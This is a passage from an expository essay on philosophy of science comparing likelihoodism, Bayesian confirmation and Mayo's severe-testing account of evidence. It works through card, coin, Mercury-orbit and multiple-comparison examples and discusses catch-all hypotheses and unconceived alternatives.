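We can illustrate the restriction by replacing "black" with "a black card other than the ace of spades". There are 25 such cards, of which 12 are spades, so the new likelihood is 0.48 and the ratio is 2.08. The report still favours the ace, but this now makes sense. For someone who already knew that the card was black, the report rules out the 13 clubs and so lowers the odds against the ace from 25:1 to 12:1.

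Restricting the law of likelihood to mutually exclusive hypotheses is not merely ad hoc, since evidence can hardly favour one hypothesis over another if both may be true. But the restriction makes the law harder to apply, because scientists do compare hypotheses that overlap. A straight line is a special case of a quadratic curve, so anyone who wants to apply the law must compare the straight line with quadratics whose squared term is not zero. The hypothesis "a black card other than the ace" is composite, since it covers 25 cards, and it has a definite likelihood only because shuffling makes them all equally probable.

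Even for exclusive hypotheses, the law is not the only way to define favouring. Bayesians can instead measure how much the evidence supports each hypothesis and see which gets more, but they have several measures to choose from. For the ace of spades and another black card, the measures disagree:

| What is compared | Ace of spades | Another black card | Which the spade favours |
|---|---|---|---|
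| Likelihood (the law) | 1 | 0.48 | the ace |
| Posterior divided by prior | 4 | 1.92 | the ace |
| Posterior minus prior | 0.06 | 0.44 | another black card |
| Likelihood divided by likelihood of the negation | 4.25 | 12.96 | another black card |

Dividing posterior by prior always ranks hypotheses in the same order as the law, because by Bayes' theorem that quotient equals P(E|H) / P(E), and P(E) is the same for every hypothesis. The measures in the last two rows also take account of the red cards. Ruling those out strongly supports "another black card" but supports the ace only a little.

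Chandler (2013), in *Contrastive Confirmation*, compared four probabilistic accounts of evidence favouring one hypothesis over another, and concluded that the law of likelihood was preferable to the alternatives. One reason to agree with him is a definition of favouring that a Bayesian can accept. Suppose you knew that one of two hypotheses was true, but not which. The evidence favours H1 over H2 if learning it would then make you more confident of H1. You are in this situation when you know that the card is black, and the report then doubles the probability of the ace, from 1/26 to 1/13.

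*Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* proves that, for two simple hypotheses that exclude each other, E favours H1 over H2 by the law of likelihood exactly when E would raise the odds of H1 against H2 for every Bayesian who accepts the likelihoods and gives both hypotheses some prior probability. This follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, since a given likelihood ratio moves the odds in the same direction whatever the prior odds. The paper credits part of the result to Chandler.

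Agreement is much harder to get if a hypothesis is composite. Every Bayesian will move towards H1 only if every member of H1 gave the evidence a higher probability than every member of H2 did. Two heads in ten tosses fails this test as evidence that a coin is biased towards tails, because a coin with a one per cent chance of heads has that bias and is less likely than a fair coin to give two heads. Someone who suspected a bias that extreme should take the two heads as a sign that the coin is fair.

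Evidence can also favour one hypothesis over another without making the first credible. The same draft describes a whitish metal, found near a tin mine, that burns with a bluish-white flame. Cerium burns blue and cadmium burns red, so the flame favours cerium over cadmium. But the metal is most probably tin, which burns bluish-white. The law is right about cerium and cadmium, but whoever chose that pair left out tin.

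### Whether equal ratios mean the same thing

In his review of Edwards, Hacking wrote that he knew of no compelling argument that the same likelihood ratio "means the same" in two unrelated problems. On this view, a geneticist who reports a ratio of 20 does not necessarily have stronger evidence than an astronomer who reports a ratio of 2 for unrelated hypotheses. Hacking was by then rarely willing to rank hypotheses by their likelihoods, and even when he was, he could not take the number itself "as an objective measure of anything". Edwards had also said that he would not attempt absolute comparisons between different hypotheses on different data.

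Royall proposed calibrating likelihood ratios with an urn that holds either only white balls or half white and half black. Each white ball drawn and put back doubles the ratio in favour of "all white", so three in a row give 8 and five give 32. Royall used these as benchmarks for fairly strong and strong evidence in any field. On his view, a ratio of 8 in genetics is as strong as the evidence from drawing three white balls in a row.

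He was right in one sense, because a likelihood ratio of 8 multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by eight, whether they concern genetics or an urn, and whatever the odds were before. For two simple hypotheses that exclude each other, it is hard to see what more "means the same" could require. But this meaning comes from the odds, so a likelihoodist who refuses to speak of the probability of hypotheses at all can't appeal to it.

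The problem is worse when researchers want one number to measure the evidence for a composite hypothesis. Vieland examines the common practice of using the member of the hypothesis that best fits the data. For two heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting chance of heads is 0.2, so the evidence for a bias towards tails over a fair coin would be 6.9. But this number can never fall below 1 if the hypothesis includes biases arbitrarily close to fair, so it can never favour fairness. It also tends to grow as researchers add adjustable parameters, whether or not there is more evidence.

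Pooling two batches of data that both seem to favour a hypothesis can also give a lower ratio than one batch gave by itself. Suppose that another ten tosses of the same coin give four heads. The best fit is now 0.4, and the ratio in favour of a bias is only 1.2. The two batches together have six heads in twenty tosses, with a best fit of 0.3 and a ratio of 5.2, which is lower than the first batch's ratio. Vieland objects that adding weak evidence for a hypothesis to strong evidence for it should not reduce the total support. Perhaps the ratio should drop, and the mistake was to read 1.2 as favouring a bias. If the prior is spread evenly over all the biases towards tails, the second batch favours the fair coin by about 1.6 to 1.

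Vieland still thinks that a proper scale for the strength of evidence is possible. She compares it to temperature, which you can't work out from the volume of a gas without also knowing its pressure. She suggests that the strength of evidence likewise depends on at least two features of the curve of likelihood ratios, such as its height and the area beneath it, and she would choose between candidate formulas by checking them against clear cases. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* is more sceptical, and leaves open that some pieces of evidence can't be ranked against each other at all, since two reasonable people may differ over which piece moves them further.

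Some uses of the law need no scale. Huang (2019), in *A Tool-Based View of Theories of Evidence*, defends likelihoodism as a tool for the historical sciences, where researchers can often compare likelihoods only roughly. His case study is how linguists reconstruct the sounds of lost languages from their descendants. A linguist comparing two candidates for an ancestral sound may have no idea how probable the surviving words are on either candidate, but still have good reason to think that one was more likely to produce them.

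## The view that a hypothesis is tested against its own negation

A linguist who shows that one candidate for an ancestral sound fits the surviving words better than another may still want to know whether to believe in it. Likelihoodists set that question aside. Bayesians think evidence can help to answer it, because they compare a hypothesis with its own negation as well as with particular rivals. On their view, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H exactly when

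P(E|H) > P(E|not-H)

Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H when it raises the probability of H. By Bayes' theorem, this happens exactly when P(E|H) is greater than P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. P(E) is an average of P(E|H) and P(E|not-H), weighted by the probabilities of H and not-H, so P(E|H) can be greater than P(E) only if it is greater than P(E|not-H). Unless H was already certain or impossible, then, E confirms H exactly when E is more probable given H than given not-H.

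### Averaging over the rivals

To find P(E|not-H), suppose that the rivals R1, R2 and so on exclude one another and that, together with H, they cover every possibility. If H is false, exactly one of them is true. Given that H is false, the probability that R1 is true and E occurs is P(R1|not-H) × P(E|R1). Adding up these products for all the rivals gives

P(E|not-H) = P(R1|not-H) × P(E|R1) + P(R2|not-H) × P(E|R2) + …

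The weights add up to 1, so this is an average of the rivals' likelihoods.

One high value doesn't make a weighted average high if most of the weight is on other values. The cart hypothesis had only an eighth of the weight, so the wet street confirmed rain even though the cart hypothesis predicted it equally well.

But if every rival with a positive probability gives E the same probability as H does, their average also equals P(E|H), and E cannot confirm H. For example, someone takes a herbal remedy for a cold and recovers within two weeks. If nearly all colds clear up in two weeks whether or not the remedy works, the recovery is no evidence that it works, even though it fits that hypothesis.

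A rival that predicts the evidence equally well also limits how probable a hypothesis can become. The wet street leaves the odds between rain and the cart at two to one, as does any other evidence that they predict equally well, so no amount of such evidence can raise the probability of rain above two thirds. The philosopher Wesley Salmon (1990) applies the same reasoning to scientific theories in *The Appraisal of Theories*. If two theories both entail the evidence, the ratio of their probabilities does not change.

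### True predictions without rivals

The hypothetico-deductive view, an older account of confirmation, leaves out rival hypotheses. On this view, scientists propose a theory, deduce an observable prediction from it and check whether the prediction is true. A true prediction supports the theory and a false one counts against it. Okasha and Thébault acknowledge in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?* that inferring a true theory from a true prediction is a fallacy in deductive logic. A wet street, for example, does not entail that it rained, even if rain always wets the street.

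Many Bayesians say their theory explains why the step is still reasonable. If H entails E, P(E|H) is 1. If E was not certain beforehand, P(E|not-H) must be less than 1, so E confirms H. The scientist need not name a rival, but the support still depends on one existing, because E could have been uncertain only if some alternative to H gave it a probability below 1.

The Bayesian version also explains how much E supports H. When H entails E, the posterior probability of H is P(H) / P(E), so a successful prediction supports H more when it was less expected. For example, the wave theory of light implies that the shadow of a small ball has a bright spot at its centre. When Salmon demonstrated this to a class, one student suspected that the ball bearing had a hole through it, a rival hypothesis that also predicted the spot, and he tested it by examining the ball closely.

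Okasha and Thébault point out that the Bayesian proof works only if E is everything the scientist learns. They adapt an example in which five guests leave a party, and the hypothesis is that each takes somebody else's hat. Suppose the guests pick hats at random. The hypothesis then has a probability of 44/120, or 0.37. An observer who learns only that the first four guests have the wrong hats should raise that probability to 44/53, or 0.83. But suppose the observer also learns that the first two guests swapped hats with each other, and so did the next two. The fifth guest must then have his own hat, so the hypothesis is false, even though its prediction about the first four came true.

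They find the same pattern in the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887. The theory that light travels through an ether predicted that the speed of light would be constant relative to the ether. On the interpretation they follow, the experiment implied that the speed was constant relative to both the ether and the moving earth. The second result counted heavily against the ether theory.

### An irrelevant addition

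The hypothetico-deductive view also faces what philosophers call the problem of irrelevant conjunction. If H entails E, then so does "H, and the mayor is left-handed". A true prediction therefore seems to support the longer claim as well, whatever we add to H.

The Bayesian must agree that the longer claim gains probability. Suppose one mayor in ten is left-handed, whatever the weather. The probability of rain together with a left-handed mayor is 0.02 before anyone looks at the street and 0.059 afterwards. But the probability that the mayor is left-handed is still 0.1, so the longer claim became more probable only because rain did.

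Whether the conjunction gets less support than rain alone depends on how we measure support. The wet street raises the probability of the conjunction by 0.04 and the probability of rain by 0.39. But both probabilities roughly triple, so a Bayesian who measures support by dividing posterior by prior has to say that the wet street supports both hypotheses equally. If we instead compare each hypothesis with its own negation, rain gets more support, with a likelihood ratio of 5.8 compared with 3.1 for the conjunction.

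Norton (2021) argues in *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics* that entailing the evidence isn't enough, because each part of a theory needs support of its own. His example is the theory that the earth came into being five minutes ago, complete with its fossils. This theory entails the fossils just as standard geology does, but nothing about the fossils favours five minutes over ten minutes or a thousand years. Geology, by contrast, has extensive evidence for its dates.

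### Jevons's pack of cards

The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons, in *The Principles of Science* (1874), imagined picking up a pack of cards and finding it in perfect numerical order. He wrote that "there are but two suppositions which we can make", that someone arranged the cards or that they fell into that order by chance. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so chance is extremely unlikely to produce perfect numerical order. Jevons called the conclusion that someone had arranged the cards "quite irresistible".

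Jevons's general rule was to divide the likelihood of each possible cause by the sum of all the likelihoods, which is Bayes' theorem with equal priors. He says that the rule applies if one or other of the supposed causes certainly exists. In his illustration, three boxes hold ten balls each, of which seven, four and three are white. Someone draws a white ball from the mixed contents, and the probability that it came from the first box is 7/14. The illustration meets his condition because the ball must have come from one of the three boxes.

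It is less clear that the list is complete in the example of the pack of cards. Jevons uses "chance" to mean "some series of conditions which, being wholly unknown in nature", cannot be known to favour that order. His second supposition is therefore a catch-all for every cause other than intention, and he gets a likelihood for it by assuming that unknown conditions favour no order over any other. But a process may favour an order without our knowing it. If there is one chance in a billion that some unintended process sorts cards, the likelihood of the catch-all is about one in a billion, and Jevons's figure is wrong by nearly sixty orders of magnitude. The evidence would still strongly favour intention, because a billion to one is enough. If the likelihoods were closer, the same assumption could determine which hypothesis the evidence favours.

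A short list of hypotheses can also include the true one, as in Jevons's example of the discovery of iron in the sun. At least sixty bright lines in the spectrum of glowing iron vapour matched dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. He put the probability of each match by chance at one half, so the probability of all sixty was less than one in 10¹⁸. He again considered only two hypotheses, iron and chance, and the iron hypothesis was true.

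### Something else

Bayesians can complete any list of hypotheses by adding "something else". The statistician L. J. Savage recommended this in a discussion published in 1962. *G.A. Barnard* (Error Statistics, 2014) reproduces part of it. Savage admitted that the probability of an observation given "something else" would be "particularly vague", but thought the method workable for anyone who could say in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. George Barnard, another statistician, said that we do not know the probability that a penny would land heads, given "something else".

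Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian, thought Barnard's point was a distraction. He held that a posterior gives the hypotheses' probabilities only on the condition that one of those on the list is true. If somebody later proposed a brilliant new hypothesis, he would add it to the list. Barnard objected that two posterior probabilities of one third need not be comparable if they came from different lists. Egon Pearson suggested that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional but forget it when they reach the answer.

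Barnard's objection is serious for anyone who prefers Bayesianism to likelihoodism because Bayesianism says what to believe. He argued that likelihoods give the odds of one hypothesis against another, and that only a probability is meant to give the odds of a hypothesis "as against the rest of the universe". A Bayesian who leaves the possibility of "something else" out of the calculation can no longer claim to give those odds.

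Sometimes we can be fairly confident of a hypothesis H without knowing how probable the evidence is under the theories we have missed. Suppose H has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.9, and its one named rival has a prior of 0.3 and a likelihood of 0.1. "Something else" has the remaining prior of 0.1. Its likelihood is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1, so the posterior of H must lie between 0.81 and 0.95.

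The philosopher Abner Shimony was less willing than Savage to call the catch-all improbable. According to Salmon, Shimony held that we learn from experience that the hypotheses of serious scientists sometimes succeed, so none of them should start with a negligible probability. But we also learn that science is difficult and that the successful theory has often been one nobody had yet conceived, so the catch-all should start with a fairly high probability. Shimony called this policy "tempered personalism" because it lets scientists use their personal probabilities within limits.

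Shimony defended the policy partly on a priori grounds, and Paul Teller objected that those arguments accomplished nothing. Shimony conceded that he had probably been wrong to separate the a priori arguments so sharply from the arguments from experience. The part of the policy that concerns the catch-all can rest on experience alone. But even a well-chosen prior does not determine how probable the evidence is if the catch-all is true.

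Salmon called that probability "utterly intractable" because estimating it would mean predicting the future history of science. He instead compared two theories directly, using the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which leaves out the catch-all. Unlike a likelihoodist, he kept the priors, which he regarded as judgements of how plausible each theory was given scientific experience.

But Salmon's solution gives only comparisons, as he acknowledged. Odds of ten to one between two theories are compatible with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09, but also with 0.009 and 0.0009. In *Is the Best Good Enough?*, Lipton (1993) points out that many decisions need more than a comparison. A doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than any other drug.

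### Mercury's orbit

The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun. Nineteenth-century astronomers calculated that the pull of the other planets, under Newton's law of gravity, could not account for about 43 seconds of arc per century of this movement.

Norton describes how astronomers tried to explain the remainder. Unseen matter was a natural explanation to try, because irregularities in the orbit of Uranus had already led to the discovery of Neptune. They looked for a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which they named Vulcan, but found nothing where it should have been. Neither a slight flattening of the sun nor the cloud of matter that causes the zodiacal light could explain the remainder. They also tried changing the exponent in Newton's law, so that gravity would not weaken exactly with the square of the distance. This could account for Mercury but did not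 fit the other planets well.

Suppose an astronomer in 1900 wants to know how probable Newton's law is, given all these findings. The numbers here are invented. Before learning about Mercury, the astronomer gives Newton's law a probability of 0.90, a different exponent 0.02 and "something else" 0.08. If Newton's law is true, the findings have a probability of 0.001, because they would require matter that had escaped every search. If the exponent is different, they have a probability of 0.0001, because a different exponent fits the orbits of the other planets poorly.

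Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.0009 for Newton's law and 0.000002 for a different exponent, so Newton's law leads by 450 to 1. But the probability of Newton's law also depends on how probable the findings are given "something else":

| Likelihood of the findings on "something else" | Posterior of Newton's law |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |

The findings slightly confirm Newton's law in the top row and nearly refute it in the bottom row, and nobody in 1900 could have said which row was right.

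Savage's advice does not help here. Even if the astronomer had given "something else" a prior probability of only 0.01 and Newton's law 0.97, a likelihood of 0.1 for "something else" would have lowered the probability of Newton's law to about a half. The catch-all can be safe to ignore when a named hypothesis makes the evidence probable, but even a small catch-all can end up with most of the probability when all the named hypotheses make the evidence very improbable.

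In November 1915, Einstein found that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, gave the right motion for Mercury. A new theory like this one, which comes out of the catch-all, needs a prior, and Bayes' theorem does not supply one. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes two options that the philosopher John Earman distinguished. We can "shave off" some of the catch-all's probability and give it to the new theory, or we can reset all our probabilities.

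Suppose the astronomer takes 0.001 from the 0.08 originally given to "something else" and assigns it to general relativity. General relativity makes the findings practically certain, so its product of prior and likelihood is 0.001, slightly more than the 0.0009 for Newton's law. A theory that started out 900 times less probable than Newton's is now slightly more probable. The findings therefore had a likelihood of at least 0.0125 (0.001 / 0.08) on the original "something else", so the table should have put the probability of Newton's law, given the findings, below a half from the start.

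This procedure is risky because the astronomer chooses the prior of 0.001 already knowing that the theory fits. Fitting the facts is less impressive if someone could have adjusted the theory to fit them. But Norton points out that Einstein's theory had no adjustable parameters and could not have fitted any other motion of Mercury.

He also says that each failure of the unseen-matter hypothesis made Einstein's theory more probable. He notes that this is a point about logic rather than history, because the competing explanations had failed before Einstein finished his theory. Until then, no one could assign the probability they lost to general relativity specifically.

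Salmon describes an earlier case of the same kind. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster argued that the wave theory of light could not explain why a gas absorbs light of one exact colour and lets through light of almost the same colour. The particle theory, which he preferred, could not explain it either. The explanation came only with a new physics of the atom, and Salmon comments that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point".

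### The best of a bad lot

Mercury also illustrates Bas van Fraassen's objection to inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should believe whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. He argues in *Laws and Symmetry* that we can choose only among the hypotheses people have actually proposed, so "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". Newton's law beat a law with a different exponent by 450 to 1, but neither was exactly true. To believe the best of the proposed hypotheses, we must already believe that the true one is probably among them.

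One answer is that evolution has equipped us to think of the right hypotheses. Van Fraassen objects that natural selection rewards past success, whereas our theories have to succeed in the future. Another answer is that scientists have to choose some theory to work with. He agrees, but says a forced choice reveals little about belief. For example, a walker who will probably die of exposure if she stays on a mountain may jump across a crevasse even if she doesn't think she is likely to make it.

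Van Fraassen then argues that our best theory is probably false. Many theories, most of them unformulated, would explain the evidence at least as well, and most of these must be false because they contradict one another. If we know nothing else that distinguishes our own theory, we should treat it as a random member of the group. This is much more doubtful, since a Bayesian need not give every member of the group the same prior. Van Fraassen says he thinks he knows what is wrong with the argument, and offers it only as a criticism of inference to the best explanation on its own terms.

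Lipton argues that the bad-lot objection undermines itself. Those who raise it accept that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have, and deny only that scientists know whether the truth is among them. But scientists can rank a theory against its negation, and one of those two must be true. If the theory ranks higher, it is more probable than not.

This reply assumes that scientists can rank a theory against its negation as reliably as they can rank two definite theories. But the negation of Newton's law includes "something else", and the astronomer of 1900 could not rank that negation above or below Newton's law without knowing how probable the evidence would be if "something else" were true.

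Lipton has a better argument, based on background theories. Scientists use theories they already accept to interpret their instruments and judge how plausible a new theory is. If those background theories were mostly far from the truth, scientists would rank new theories unreliably. But the background theories were themselves ranked best among earlier candidates. So if scientists do rank reliably, the earlier candidates must often have included a theory that was at least approximately true.

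The qualification "approximately" matters in the case of Mercury. Astronomers used Newton's law to calculate where Vulcan should be, accurately enough to show that it wasn't there. The law was therefore accurate enough to serve as background, even though it left out what was needed to explain Mercury's orbit. Lipton's argument gives some reason to think that our best theories are close to the truth, but not that the exact truth is on the list of hypotheses considered.

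Other philosophers change the rule instead. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, would allow an inference to the best explanation only when we have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. This would delay the inference until relatively late in an inquiry. The restriction seems sensible, but general relativity was not easily available in 1900, so the astronomer could have followed the rule without considering that theory.

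### The argument from history

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) uses the history of science to support the worry about missing theories. As Votsis summarises the argument in a review, scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternatives that the available evidence supported about as well as the theories accepted at the time. Stanford infers that our own fundamental theories probably have such alternatives too.

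*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts this in Bayesian form. If at least one unconceived theory is as plausible as our best theory, the catch-all must be at least as probable as our best theory. Evidence can eliminate the named rivals, but it is hard to see how evidence could count against a theory that nobody has stated. Our best theory can therefore end up at most as probable as the catch-all, and its probability can never rise much above a half.

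This ceiling has the same source as the ceiling of two thirds on rain. It holds only if the unconceived theory continues to predict the evidence as well as our best theory does. This can happen even when our best theory makes many surprising predictions that all come true. General relativity gives almost the same results as Newton's law wherever Newton's law had succeeded, so none of those successes counted against general relativity.

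Norton accepts that our current best theory may not be the one the evidence truly supports best. He denies that this prevents us from finding the answer, because theories that differ on a matter of fact must differ somewhere in what we could observe. He also notes that Newton's mechanics is still accurate enough for nearly every purpose. Both points hold for gravity, but they concern what evidence can eventually settle. The astronomer of 1900 would still have been wrong to be confident that Newton's law was exactly true.

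*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that Stanford's historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when there are some, not that there are some now. A long period of stability might be evidence that there are none, if scientists tried hard to find alternatives during that time and had the freedom and money to do so.

If so, the catch-all can lose probability without anyone working out what it predicts. Suppose the probability that a serious unconceived alternative exists is 0.5, and that if one exists, a century of searching has a 0.8 chance of finding it. If nobody finds one in that time, the probability that one exists falls to 0.17. But finding an alternative can take longer than a century, as general relativity came more than two centuries after Newton's law. If a century of searching has only a 0.2 chance of success, finding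 nothing lowers the probability only to 0.44.

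## The view that a test must have been likely to expose an error

A fruitless search for rival theories counts against them only to the extent that the search was likely to find one. Mayo makes this the general rule for evidence. On her view, data support a hypothesis H only if two conditions hold:

1. H agrees with the data.
2. If H were false, the test would very probably have given a result that agreed with H less well.

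A test that meets the second condition is severe, and its severity is the probability of that less favourable result. A claim can be probable without having passed such a test. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) gives the example of the Higgs particle. Physicists thought it probable before about 2012, when they came to regard it as well tested.

### Calculating severity

In one of Mayo's examples, someone measures the temperature of a body of water 100 times. Single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees Fahrenheit, so the average of all 100 has a standard error of 1 degree. The average is 152 degrees.

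To find out how severely this tests the claim that the true mean is above 150, we suppose that the claim is false. If the true mean were exactly 150, the average would have been below 152 about 98 per cent of the time, and if it were lower still, even more often. The claim therefore passes with a severity of 0.98. Bolder claims do worse on the same data:

| Claim about the true mean | Severity, given an average of 152 |
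|---|---|
| above 150 | 0.98 |
| above 151 | 0.84 |
| above 152 | 0.50 |
| above 153 | 0.16 |

An observed average of 152 is vastly more probable if the true mean is 153 than if it is 100, so comparing likelihoods can make 153 look well supported. Mayo calls it a fallacy to treat the data as good evidence for 153 for that reason, since the true mean may be neither. A careful likelihoodist would say only that the data favour 153 over 100. Mayo objects to grading likelihood ratios on a scale where a ratio between 10 and 30 counts as "strong evidence" for the favoured hypothesis.

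How much severity to require is a separate choice. If the true mean is exactly 150, the claim that it is above 150 will reach a severity of 0.95 in one test out of twenty, however many measurements each test uses. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* argues that severity does not converge as samples grow unless the required level depends on the sample size.

The second condition seems to bring back the catch-all, since it depends on what would happen if H were false. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* considers the hypothesis that someone is merely guessing and so has a one-half chance of being right. The negation of this hypothesis covers every other chance of being right, and according to the paper, Mayo has the same difficulty as the Bayesian in finding the probability of the data given that negation.

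The temperature example suggests an answer. Mayo considers only the false case that is hardest to tell from the truth, a mean of exactly 150. She therefore doesn't need the priors that averaging over all the ways the claim could be false would require. The method suits claims with a boundary, such as "above 150", but it cannot give high severity to the claim that a chance is exactly one half, because a chance of 0.501 would produce almost the same results.

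It also needs a statistical model that sets out the possibilities, so Mayo does not claim to test a large theory all at once. The eclipse measurements of 1919 could test whether the sun bends starlight by more than the Newtonian amount. Finding that it does would not establish general relativity, because something other than Einstein's gravity might have bent the light. Scientists had to refute the proposals for saving Newton's law one by one, and many of these fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. Mayo would not give an astronomer in 1900 a probability for Newton's law, only a report on which departures from it astronomers had looked for, and how well.

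### Twenty chances of a hit

Suppose a researcher thinks a legend describes the movements of the sun, and checks 20 possible resemblances between the two. Each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing by accident, independently of the others. The researcher finds one and reports it.

If the researcher had checked only that resemblance, the claim of a real connection would have passed with a severity of 0.95. But the researcher checked 20, and the chance that none of them appears by accident is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one accidental hit is about 0.64. The method would probably have produced something to report even if the legend had nothing to do with the sun. The reported resemblance is therefore weak support for the theory, however well it fits, because the researcher selected it for fitting.

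The researcher could correct for the search by requiring rarer resemblances. If each had only a 0.25 per cent chance of appearing by accident, the chance of finding at least one accidental resemblance among the 20 would again be just under 5 per cent. Finding several resemblances would also be more impressive than finding one, since even at the original 5 per cent chance each, four or more would appear by accident less than 2 per cent of the time. Or the researcher could state the resemblance as a hypothesis and look for it in new material, where it would again have only a 5 per cent chance of appearing by accident.

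The 0.64 figure includes the chance that one or more of the other 19 resemblances would appear, though none did. A likelihood comparison leaves that chance out. If the theory makes the reported resemblance certain, the likelihood ratio of the theory to accident is 1 / 0.05, or 20, whether the researcher checked one resemblance or twenty.

Why should we count a hit on any resemblance, rather than on the one that appeared? Mayo answers this question for a clinical trial in which a drug shows no benefit, and the researcher then searches the patients by age, sex, employment and so on until some subgroup has done better with the drug. She counts the chance of finding any such subgroup because she wants to avoid mistaking a chance difference for a real effect, and any subgroup could have led to that mistake. The calculation therefore depends on what the researcher would have reported if the results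 had been different, which we cannot learn from the data alone.

### Peirce on the probability of methods

Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, presents Peirce as a forerunner of this view. She quotes his statement that his theory "only says how frequently, in this universe," a form of inference "would lead us right". Peirce thought the probability of a hypothesis would have to be a frequency across many universes, and asked whether we could collect statistics from them on how often matter is made of atoms. He also distrusted subjective probabilities because they express only how well a new idea agrees with what we already think.

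Peirce's rule about stating hypotheses in advance follows from this view of probability. In *§16. Reasoning from Samples*, he says his account of induction is distinctive because it leads to two rules that people often break. One is that the sample must be random. The other concerns the characteristic whose frequency we want to estimate. In a manuscript transcribed on FromThePage, he calls for a "predesignate character", meaning one chosen beforehand. We may know how often a method gives the right answer for characteristics chosen in advance, but that figure doesn't apply to one we chose because it stood out in the sample.

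Mayo retells Peirce's best illustration. A Dr Playfair had noticed that the specific gravities of three forms of carbon were all roots of carbon's atomic weight, 12. He extended the formula to other elements, but had to modify it in half the cases to make it fit. Peirce paired each element's specific gravity with a different element's atomic weight, so that any agreement had to be accidental, and found about as many agreements as Playfair had.

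Mayo is right that Peirce gave probabilities to methods rather than hypotheses and wanted hypotheses stated before the test. But Peirce's probability is how often a method succeeds over many uses, whereas severity concerns how well one test probed one claim, and Mayo herself supplies the argument from the first to the second.

Peirce also attached numbers only to inferences from a sample to a class. He admired Maxwell's hypothesis that light is an electromagnetic vibration because it led to predictions of quite a different kind from those first intended, such as the pressure of light. Yet he said the strength of this kind of support is not a measurable quantity. Mayo reasonably interprets this strength as severity that we can judge only roughly. Peirce conceded in *MS 475-476 (1903)* that the theory in one of his earlier essays applied strictly only to "the very highest kind of induction".

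Mayo is less strict than Peirce about stating hypotheses in advance. She argues in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that new evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a severe test. She accepts DNA matching, for example, even though the investigator finds the suspect by searching. If the chance of an accidental match is one in a billion per profile, searching a million profiles gives about a 0.001 chance of at least one, compared with 0.64 for the legend.

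### Whether error rates belong to the evidence

Royall agreed that the chance of misleading results matters when planning a study. But in a passage that Mayo quotes, he wrote that after the experiment such probabilities "are not relevant for interpreting the results". The researcher with the legend has 20 results, one hit and 19 misses. These would be the same if the researcher had cared about only one resemblance from the beginning, and a likelihoodist sees no reason for the researcher's intentions to change what the results show about the legend.

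The disagreement is sharpest over when to stop collecting data. Suppose an experimenter is testing whether a mean is zero. She checks the result after every observation and stops as soon as it passes the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. If the mean really is zero, she has a 32 per cent chance of passing the threshold within 50 observations, and she is certain to pass it eventually. The statisticians Edwards, Lindman and Savage acknowledged this in 1963, but held that her data provide exactly the same evidence as if she had fixed the number of observations beforehand.

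Mayo replies that we can also use error rates to assess the case at hand. In an example from *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, she weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip, and all three show a gain of at least four pounds. None shows any change when she weighs three copies of a book. She concludes that she has gained weight, because the scales would very probably have revealed an error if there had been one. It would be absurd, she says, to conclude only that this procedure seldom misleads people in the long run. Similarly, she complains that a search for resemblances did a poor job of testing this particular claim.

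As with Royall's trick deck, she does not accept low priors as the remedy. One laboratory might find a hypothesis by searching its data while another states the same hypothesis in advance, and the hypothesis can hardly have a different prior in each. Explanations that people find in their data are also often very convincing, so their priors may not be low. Her main objection is that assigning a low prior treats a fault in the test as a fault in the hypothesis.

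Bayesians can partly meet her concern without using error rates. Suppose that at most one of the 20 resemblances is genuine, that each has a prior of 0.01 of being the genuine one, and that a genuine resemblance is certain to appear. If only the seventh appears, the probability that it is genuine rises from 0.01 to 0.2. But the probability that any of them is genuine stays at 0.2, because the hit raises it exactly as much as the 19 misses lower it. A Bayesian therefore agrees that the search did not support the idea that the legend has some connection with the sun.

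This calculation requires the researcher to disclose the misses. If she reports only that there was a hit, the Bayesian must consider how probable that report would be without any connection. That probability is 0.64, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. Both sides therefore have reason to ask how people chose what to report when they conceal part of a search. The two sides still disagree about an experimenter who reports every observation and says that she stopped when she liked the result.

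### A severe test of an improbable hypothesis

The Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson objected in 1997 that a hypothesis can pass a severe test and still be almost certainly false. gsganden (2011), in *Howson's Argument Against the Severity Requirement*, believes Howson was the first to make this objection to Mayo in print. Howson's example, like Royall's, is a test for a rare disease. If one person in a thousand is ill and 5 per cent of healthy people test positive, a positive result means only about a 2 per cent chance of illness. Yet the result seems to meet both of Mayo's conditions, since a healthy person had a 95 per cent chance of testing negative. Howson accused Mayo of the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how common something is when judging whether it is present.

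Mayo denied that the positive result was severe. A test for breast cancer, for instance, might also respond to a harmless breast disease, so a positive result would do little to rule out the harmless disease. gsganden replies that Howson can stipulate a case with no such disease. He adds that Mayo allows the broader claim that some breast disease is present to pass severely, even though that claim may also be improbable.

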